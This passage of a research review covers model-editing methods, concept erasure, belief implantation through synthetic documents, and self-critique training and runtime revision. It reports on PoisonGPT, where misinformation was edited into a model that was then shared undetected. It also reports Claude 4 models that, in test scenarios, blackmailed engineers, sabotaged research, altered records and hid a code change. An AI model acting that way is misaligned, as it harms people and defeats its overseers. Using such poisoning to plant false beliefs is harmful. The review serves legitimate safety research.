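ROME fits the new fact exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting it against preserving the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for the edited key (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to its target. The output for the related key moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 1.0), half as far as under ROME. An editor can give the new facts more weight, but this damages the old ones more, and the damage accumulates over successive batches.

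Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade-off. Before adding a change to the weights, they remove every part of it that would affect the preserved keys. They multiply Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The layer then returns the same values as before for all the keys in K₀, whatever Δ is:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

To build P, Fang and colleagues keep only the directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component. Real keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so this requires a threshold, and the equation holds only approximately. The researchers then minimise the error on the new facts plus two penalties, one on the size of the change and one on its effect on facts from earlier edits.

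If the editor of the two-dimensional memory wants to protect the related key (0.8, 0.6), the whole edit has to use the only direction perpendicular to it, (0.6, −0.8). Without the penalties, the edited key still maps to (0, 1) and the protected key's value stays the same. But the value for the unrelated key, which ROME left unchanged, now changes from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the edit has many more directions available, but the same principle applies. The projection protects the keys in the sample, and the edit may change the values of keys outside the sample by an unusually large amount.

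Fang and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in succession:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

This is a large improvement, although AlphaEdit helped less on GPT-J, where MEMIT already achieved 98.6% efficacy. Fang and colleagues report that the projection improved most existing methods by an average of 36.7% across models and datasets. But specificity on Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points, so the guarantee evidently does not cover many of the neighbouring facts that CounterFact tests.

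Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and obtained nearly the same three scores. They could not reproduce a fourth, which measures whether longer texts are consistent with the new fact. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged the model's general abilities and its behaviour on a test of when it refuses requests, which is a serious problem if the edits were meant to improve safety. Results on newer models were uneven. On a small Llama 3.2 model, for example, efficacy was 91.7% but specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

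### Protecting abilities instead of activations

AlphaEdit forbids any change to the values of the preserved keys, even one that would not affect what the model writes. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is stricter than necessary, and allows the values to change as long as the model still predicts ordinary text as well as before.

If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, CrispEdit minimises the error on the new facts subject to

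(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

G is a matrix of curvatures, estimated from a sample of text, that measures how quickly the model's predictions on that text deteriorate as the weights move in each direction. ε is the damage the editor will accept. In practice, CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts and removes the part of each update that lies in high-curvature directions.

For a large model G is far too big to compute, so Ikram and colleagues approximate the curvature within a layer by a product:

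curvature ≈ λ_in × λ_out

Here λ_in measures how much ordinary text uses a direction in the layer's input, and λ_out measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a direction in the layer's output. Suppose λ_in is 10 and λ_out is 0.0001. The curvature is only 0.001, so CrispEdit could permit the change. AlphaEdit considers only the input, so it would block the change. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, CrispEdit's constraint allows every change that AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows.

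They compared the two methods after 3,000 edits to the instruction-following version of Llama 3. The edited model had to write out its answer, which a second language model then judged. This was a harder test than most earlier work used. Only some prompts came with a question-answering context. The last two columns below give scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which the unedited model scored 69.5%.

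| Dataset | Correct with context: AlphaEdit | Correct with context: CrispEdit | Correct without context: AlphaEdit | Correct without context: CrispEdit | MMLU: AlphaEdit | MMLU: CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 70.1% | 80.5% | 48.1% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| CounterFact | 74.9% | 79.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% | 47.4% | 69.3% |
| WikiBigEdit | 72.9% | 77.0% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 58.5% | 69.3% |

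CrispEdit preserved the model's existing abilities much better than AlphaEdit did. On zsRE it was also faster, taking about 4 minutes where AlphaEdit took more than 7 hours. But without the context, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded more often on two of the three datasets, by a very large margin on WikiBigEdit. A version of CrispEdit that edits in successive batches narrowed that gap but did not close it.

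AlphaEdit's efficacy is almost 99% on CounterFact but 50.5% here. The two scores come from different versions of the model and different numbers of edits, so the change of test doesn't explain the whole fall. But making the new answer more probable than the old one is clearly a weaker result than making the model say it. The choice of test may also explain why AlphaEdit looks stable after 3,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's study but damaging after the same number in this one.

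### Erasing a concept

Replacing individual facts is a poor way to remove a whole subject. To make a model forget uranium, an editor would have to find and change every fact about uranium stored in the model. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) propose PISCES, a method that searches the weights for the concept itself.

PISCES uses a slightly different picture of the MLP. Each neuron has its own output vector vᵢ, which is a column of W, and the MLP adds up these vectors in proportion to the neurons' activations aᵢ:

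MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Each vector may mix several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. The SAE was trained on MLP outputs, which are sums of the vectors vᵢ, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply it to the vectors directly.

In the first stage, they identify the SAE features that represent the concept. They multiply each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the words the feature most promotes or suppresses. They then select the features whose words mostly concern the concept and check the selection by hand.

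In the second stage, they run every vector vᵢ through the SAE and select those in which one of these features is strong. The cut-off is a fraction τ of the feature's highest value in any vector. They edit only the selected vectors because the SAE rebuilds each vector with a small error, and the errors would add up if they edited them all.

The third stage removes the concept by setting its feature to a negative value in each selected vector, rebuilding the vector with the SAE's decoder and writing the result into the model. Suppose an SAE has two features, one for sport and one for uranium, and the uranium feature's highest value is 1. With τ = 0.5, a vector with strengths (0.5, 0.8) qualifies for editing and might become (0.5, −0.5), so that its neuron pushes the model away from uranium. A vector with strengths (0.9, 0.2) is not edited, so it keeps its small uranium component.

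Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods made for unlearning. One of these, RMU, fine-tunes the model's internal representations. The other, ELM, trains a small set of additional weights to change what the model outputs. All the scores are percentages of the original model's accuracy:

| Model | Method | Questions on the erased concept | Questions on similar subjects | Erased concept after retraining |
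|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

The first column measures efficacy and the second specificity. PISCES's lead in efficacy over the best rival is too small to mean much on either model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) similarly found PISCES comparable to RMU on open-ended questions about eight concepts. Its advantage in specificity is clear on Gemma but not on Llama. The methods designed for single facts did badly at this task, as the researchers expected. On Gemma, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each cut the model's accuracy on similar subjects by about 60%.

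The last column shows the largest difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing any passage that contained an answer to the test questions. A model that had lost the knowledge should not have recovered those answers. After RMU and ELM, the models recovered most or all of them. After PISCES, they recovered fewer but still reached more than half of their original accuracy.

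PISCES can remove only what the SAE has found. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. The SAE had no clear features for uranium, the one concept here that a safety team would care about, and PISCES worked less well on it. If SAEs often miss rare features, as the experiments on artificial activations suggest, dangerous technical knowledge may be among the harder things to erase this way.

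### Editing a tendency

Tendencies usually lack the names that give an editor a starting point for facts and concepts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL by treating the description of an action as the subject. The last token of that description supplies the key, and the new judgement serves as the new fact. This fits ROME's format, but each edit changes the model's judgement of only one action.

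The medical assistant that gave in to its user is harder to correct by editing, because users can object in countless ways to advice about countless conditions. No single key represents all of these, and an edit broad enough to cover them might also make the assistant ignore new symptoms. CrispEdit is more promising because it needs examples of the desired behaviour rather than a subject, but Ikram and colleagues' tests on language models used datasets of facts. For now, developers who want to change a tendency without retraining more often use steering, which does not change the weights.

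## What an edit changes and what it leaves in place

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may do so on a benchmark but still describe the view over Seattle from the top. A developer who edits a model to make it safer needs to know how it will behave in conversations that no benchmark covers. Experiments on this have mostly been discouraging for methods that rewrite individual facts.

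### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's choice of layer is based on the reasonable assumption that a fact should be edited in the layer where causal tracing locates it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on individual facts instead of averages.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to each answer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by

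(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 achieves 0.6 of a possible increase of 0.8, or 75%.

If the assumption were right, edits would work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet both methods work well.

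One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing one the model already got right. Across all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

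An edit at one layer may be able to override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, tracing can correctly identify where a model stores a fact without showing where to edit it. Interpretability researchers often confirm that they have found a mechanism by changing it and observing the expected effect, but a successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

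*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that the value of localisation depends on the localisation method. Some components look up a fact, while others convert it into the form the answer needs. Methods that search for large effects on the output tend to find the second kind, and editing those components can block one form of the answer while leaving the knowledge available in others. Fine-tuning the components that look up the fact produced more robust edits. The two findings are compatible, because there may be many places where an edit can change an answer and far fewer where it can remove the underlying knowledge. A developer who wants to erase dangerous knowledge has to find the places where it can be removed.

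### The consequences of a changed fact

When a fact changes, other facts should change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. In one of their examples, an editor adds a fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe, to the siblings of the musician Prince. The model should then answer as follows:

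| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession is now among them |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them, since Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now among them, since this is Prince's full name |
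| Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 such questions per edit. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, the average accuracy of ROME, MEMIT and MEND was between 38% and 66%. Models nearly always applied an edit to other names for the same subject, but they were much worse at applying its logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts that depend on each other.

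In samples of 200 ROME failures on each of three models, the model kept its old answer at most 27% of the time. In the other cases, it declined to answer, gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The models could therefore draw many of the right inferences from a fact in the prompt, but the edit had failed to store the fact in a form they could use in the same way.

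ROME's formula suggests why an edit can miss its logical consequences. The correction affects other inputs according to how much their keys overlap with the edited key, not whether the facts are logically connected. Carminowe's key may be very different from Prince's, so an edit about Prince may not lead the model to say that Carminowe has a brother. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects of edits mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations. Larger models did better in the 2023 tests, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

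### Benchmark scores and ordinary use

Many high scores for editing also come from tests that are easier than answering a user. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers, starting each edit from an unedited copy of the model. Under the usual tests, six editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time on average. When the models had to answer as they would in normal use, the average fell to 38.9%.

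The usual tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model generates its answer. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each word as one token, and the edited model begins with "Albert". The tester marks this wrong, then supplies "Wilhelm" and asks for the next word. With this help, the model may well produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two out of three. A user would get "Albert" and whatever the model wrote after it.

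These tests also cut the model off once its output is as long as the correct answer. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The cut-off would have hidden this repetition and, in other cases, a false statement.

To find out how much each shortcut contributed, Yang and colleagues removed them one after another on 3,000 questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

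| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Also stop supplying the correct earlier tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Also give no credit for partly correct answers | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Also let the answer run to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 14 points, and removing the cut-off lowered them by 18 to 23. Two methods that store edits in added memory modules almost always failed under realistic conditions, which pulled the average down to 38.9%. ROME still corrected more than half of the errors.

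Those results came from one edit per model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, ROME and MEMIT succeeded at most 0.2% of the time under realistic conditions, and the models gave hardly any of their former answers to unrelated questions. Models edited by fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of the new facts, depending on the model, but also lost most of their unrelated knowledge. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but no batch-editing method reached 30% success.

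Fang and colleagues report a much higher score for ROME after 2,000 edits because they use an easier test, which checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that had lost all its knowledge might pass this test about half the time by chance. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which tolerates far more edits than ROME does.

### What it takes to implant a belief

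A model could reliably give the edited answer and still treat it as an isolated phrase. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how deeply a model "believes" an implanted fact by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that a language model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. The target model then trains on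 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Marks and colleagues had planted their hidden objective in a similar way.

To test whether a model used the cake fact, the researchers gave it tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

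AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent account that the model could reason from. With the system prompt, the model used the fact but often abandoned it under pressure. After training on synthetic documents, the model usually used the fact and defended it, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, more time to reason made almost no difference to facts implanted by training on synthetic documents.

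The synthetic documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements generally classified facts from the synthetic documents as true, except for the most absurd. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe might pick up superficial traces of the training documents, so detecting a difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the fact.

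The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because it edits single statements and the researchers had to break a story of several paragraphs into separate edits. But most safety applications would need connected changes like these. The method that worked best also used the least knowledge of the model's internals. It trained on a large amount of text without choosing where in the model to make the edit. This weakens the hope that understanding where a model keeps its knowledge will make its beliefs easier to correct.

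### From facts to goals and values

Editing would be much more useful for alignment if it could change a model's goal. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an essay that is mostly sceptical of the idea, cites John Wentworth's argument that this might be possible by "retargeting the search". Suppose a capable model plans by running a general search procedure that takes a goal as its input, much as a route planner takes a destination. If researchers could find the model's representation of the goal, they could replace it, and the model would use all its planning ability to pursue the new one. A single edit would change behaviour even in situations nobody had anticipated. The argument assumes that interpretability tools are perfect and that the model keeps its goal in one replaceable place.

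The essay objects that current methods leave any such goal unchanged. In its example, developers don't want a chatbot to help people find poisonous mushrooms, so they overwrite every fact it has about where these grow. If the chatbot had the goal of poisoning people, it could still tell them that foraging is easy and that the warnings are a conspiracy. The developers would also need a complete list of the relevant facts, which is the same coverage problem that weakens an audit of a model's circuits.

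Values are also harder to write down than facts. *CounterMoral* contains more than 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories. In one, confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". In another, funding wildlife conservation protects "tourism" instead of "biodiversity". The Space Needle cannot be in both Seattle and Paris, but conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism. The new answer therefore does not contradict the old one, and a model could give it without any change in its values.

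Ripa and Davies deliberately chose unconventional judgements for their dataset as a hard test. They reason that if editing can move a model away from its usual ethical answers, it should also be able to make the changes developers want. This doesn't quite follow, because a model could label an action differently without acting any differently.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, come closer to testing conduct. They use ROME, fine-tuning and instructions in the prompt to edit either what an AI agent does in a described situation or how it judges an action. They report that this steers agents in the chosen situations and can also improve or worsen their answers to moral questions in other situations.

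Such shifts are some evidence for the hopeful view, since they suggest that different moral judgements depend on something an editor can change. But Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that leaves behaviour unchanged outside the chosen situations, and by that standard a broad shift is a side effect. If a malicious edit makes an agent's moral answers worse, it may have damaged the model, though damage would not as easily explain a broad improvement after a benevolent edit. Prompt instructions also leave the weights unchanged, so results from that method can't show whether values have a location in the network.

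None of these experiments found a goal and replaced it, and Slocum and colleagues did not test whether synthetic documents can implant values. Better interpretability might make it possible to retarget a model's goal, but for now this remains a proposal.

### How long an edit lasts

Editing has one clear advantage over explanation, because an edit stays in effect at runtime without anyone having to act on it. A defender of editing can therefore reply that the complaint about analysis having no effect on the running model does not apply to editing.

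A user can't tell from the edited weights whether an edit affected a particular answer, and may get the old answer by phrasing a question differently. Further training can also undo an edit. Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new purpose, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that this can remove edits even when the new training data is unrelated to them. Fine-tuning all the weights removed many more edits than training only a small set of added weights.

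AlphaEdit may be especially vulnerable to later training, which can erase new facts by changing the directions where AlphaEdit stores them, with little effect on the rest of the model. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models retain edited facts less well than facts from their original training. It suggests that original training spreads a fact over many layers and phrasings, while an edit often concentrates it in one layer. Freezing the edited layer during later training helped preserve the edits, but a developer who releases the weights cannot make others freeze it.

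Further training can also bring back knowledge that an edit was meant to remove. An edit may block the usual route to an answer but leave much of the underlying knowledge intact, so a little training on related text can make it accessible again. This would explain why the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited recovered erased concepts after training on texts that did not contain the test answers.

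Someone who wants the missing knowledge may not need to train the model. The mushroom essay points out that a user could paste a document on poisonous species into the prompt and ask questions about it. A model with access to a search engine could find such a document itself. Erasing a fact from the weights doesn't stop the model from using that fact when it appears in the prompt, and the experiments with "Imagine that" showed how well models can reason from what they have just read.

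The same methods can insert falsehoods, because ROME's formula does not depend on whether the new fact is true. Most of the tests described here implanted false facts on purpose. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited misinformation into a model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, nobody detected the edit until the researchers disclosed it.

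The weaknesses of editing matter less to an attacker than to a developer. An attacker may need only one false answer to one question, and can choose an edit that works, whereas a developer may need thousands of corrections that hold in every context and survive later training.

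## How self-critique works and when it improves an answer

In self-critique, a model applies a general standard, such as "do not help people break the law", to whatever it has just written. Model editing, by contrast, requires someone to decide in advance which facts to change. Developers use self-critique during training, to produce better examples for fine-tuning, and at runtime, to improve an answer before the user receives it.

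### One prompt through Constitutional AI

The best-known training method comes from *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution. They also collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about a quarter of these, and a language model generated the rest.

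One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In its first draft, the model recommended an app that would log the user in. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the plan and warned of legal trouble.

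The researchers then discarded the draft and the critique and attached the revision to the original question, as if it were the model's first answer. This had the same format as the original exchange, so they could repeat the process. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would remain useful.

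The next stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. For the wifi question, one might refuse curtly while the other explained the objection. A feedback model compared the answers using a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The probability it gave each answer, such as 0.8 for answer A, became the training label. The researchers combined these labels with human judgements of helpfulness and trained a preference model on them to score answers. They then trained the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. This is RLHF with a model judging harm instead of people, though people still wrote the principles.

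Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. The new models also tended to explain their objections, while the older ones often gave evasive replies. The researchers judged from inspection that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the written critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about equally well. Many critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were usually less harmful than the drafts. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique before it was correct, and even weaker evidence that the critique described how the model had produced the draft.

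### What has changed since 2022

Later methods make the standard more detailed. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) breaks three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, such as whether a reply contains slurs. A judge model answers the relevant questions about a draft, and the assistant uses the results to write a revision. A developer can then see which question an answer failed, which wouldn't be possible with a single score.

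Anthropic now uses self-critique as one step in producing training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company dealt with Claude 4 models' tendency to blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for those models had consisted of chats without tools, but the models could use tools in the blackmail test.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to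 about 3%.

In their most efficient dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, a situation unlike those in the tests. Claude writes and improves the user's request, then writes a reply. Finally, it reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and rewrites the reply to match that section more closely. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%.

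This result is compatible with the earlier finding that critiques made little difference in large models, because Bai and colleagues removed only the written critique and kept the revision, whereas Kutasov and colleagues removed the revision itself. Both results are consistent with the idea that most of the benefit comes from giving a model the standard and having it rewrite its answer. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the draft and the rewrite in a single step.

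Developers have also begun to teach models the standard itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In tests on smaller models, the improvements from constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

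These results come from a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from cheating in training environments that reward cheating. In later work, Anthropic acknowledged the progress on blackmail but found other harmful behaviour in new simulated deployments, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a code change.

### Revising an answer at runtime

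The simplest version of runtime self-critique is the loop described by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, using three different prompts. If M is the model and x the task, the steps are

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)
fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here y₀ is the first draft, fbₜ is the feedback on draft t, and yₜ₊₁ is the next draft. The last prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed, or after four rounds.

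In one example, the task was to write code that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The first draft added them one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the code could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, which the next draft did.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. These are four of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (share of comparisons won) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
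| Writing a sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The method worked best where the critic could identify a visible flaw, such as a missing concept or a dull reply. It made almost no difference in mathematics, where a wrong solution can look as orderly as a right one. When ChatGPT was the critic, it responded "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

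The researchers also read 35 failed attempts at mathematics and code. In 61% of them the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misplaced the error. The other 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly. In these attempts, the model had more trouble finding and diagnosing errors than rewriting the answer.

Some of the gains from self-critique may have come from clearer instructions in the feedback prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined the task of writing a sentence from given concepts, on which Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. The feedback prompt had explained the task more fully than the initial prompt did. With a fuller initial prompt, the first draft alone scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A developer who sees an improvement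 from self-critique should therefore check whether clearer initial instructions would have done better with less computation.

### When revision raises accuracy

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a calculation shows when revision helps. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The model detects a share d of the wrong answers and corrects a share r of those. It also changes a share f of the right answers into wrong ones.

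After revision, the right answers that survive make up a(1 − f) of the total. The repaired ones add (1 − a)dr. The new accuracy is therefore

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

Suppose a = 0.80, d = 0.5 and r = 0.6. Repairs then add 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 to accuracy. If f is 0.05, the model spoils 0.04 of the answers, and accuracy rises to 0.82. If f is 0.10, it spoils 0.08, and accuracy falls to 0.78. The same ability to find and repair errors can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model spoils a correct answer.

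Revision raises accuracy only if

f < (1 − a)dr / a

In the illustration, the limit is 7.5%. With the same d and r, it falls to about 1.6% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so it must be much more selective about which answers it changes.

More rounds of revision do not remove the problem. If the rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach dr / (dr + f) as the number of rounds increased. This limit is about 0.86 when f is 0.05 and 0.75 when f is 0.10. In practice the rates would change, because errors that survive several rounds are probably harder to find.

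*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 66% of 500 mathematics problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors without help. A DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. If those correction rates stand for dr, GPT-3.5 could turn up to 14% of its right answers into wrong ones before revision lowered its accuracy, but the DeepSeek model only about 1%.

The paper calls it a paradox that the weaker model corrected a larger share of its errors, and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. This is plausible, but 94% accuracy leaves only about 30 errors, of which the DeepSeek model corrected about five. A few more corrections would have made the two shares equal.

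Another of its results conflicts with the formula's assumption that a model has to detect an error before repairing it. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. It may have corrected some of them by solving the problems again. The combined rate of repair, dr, is therefore easier to interpret than d or r alone.

### Self-correction without outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own judgement. As *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, an improvement that depends on outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

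Huang and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. They asked models to answer, review their answers and try again. In a second version of the experiment, they used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
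| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Stopping the model once its answer is right sets f to zero, because the model can't then change that answer to a wrong one. Every model did worse after reviewing its work without being told when to stop. GPT-4's mathematics score, measured on only 200 questions, fell four points, so it changed at least 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers. The common-sense test was multiple choice, so telling a model that its answer was wrong also eliminated one option.

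The wording of the request also mattered, possibly because a model told to look for faults finds some that aren't there. Llama 2 initially solved 62.0% of the mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to 43.5% after a prompt to report any serious problems in its answer, but only to 58.0% after a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

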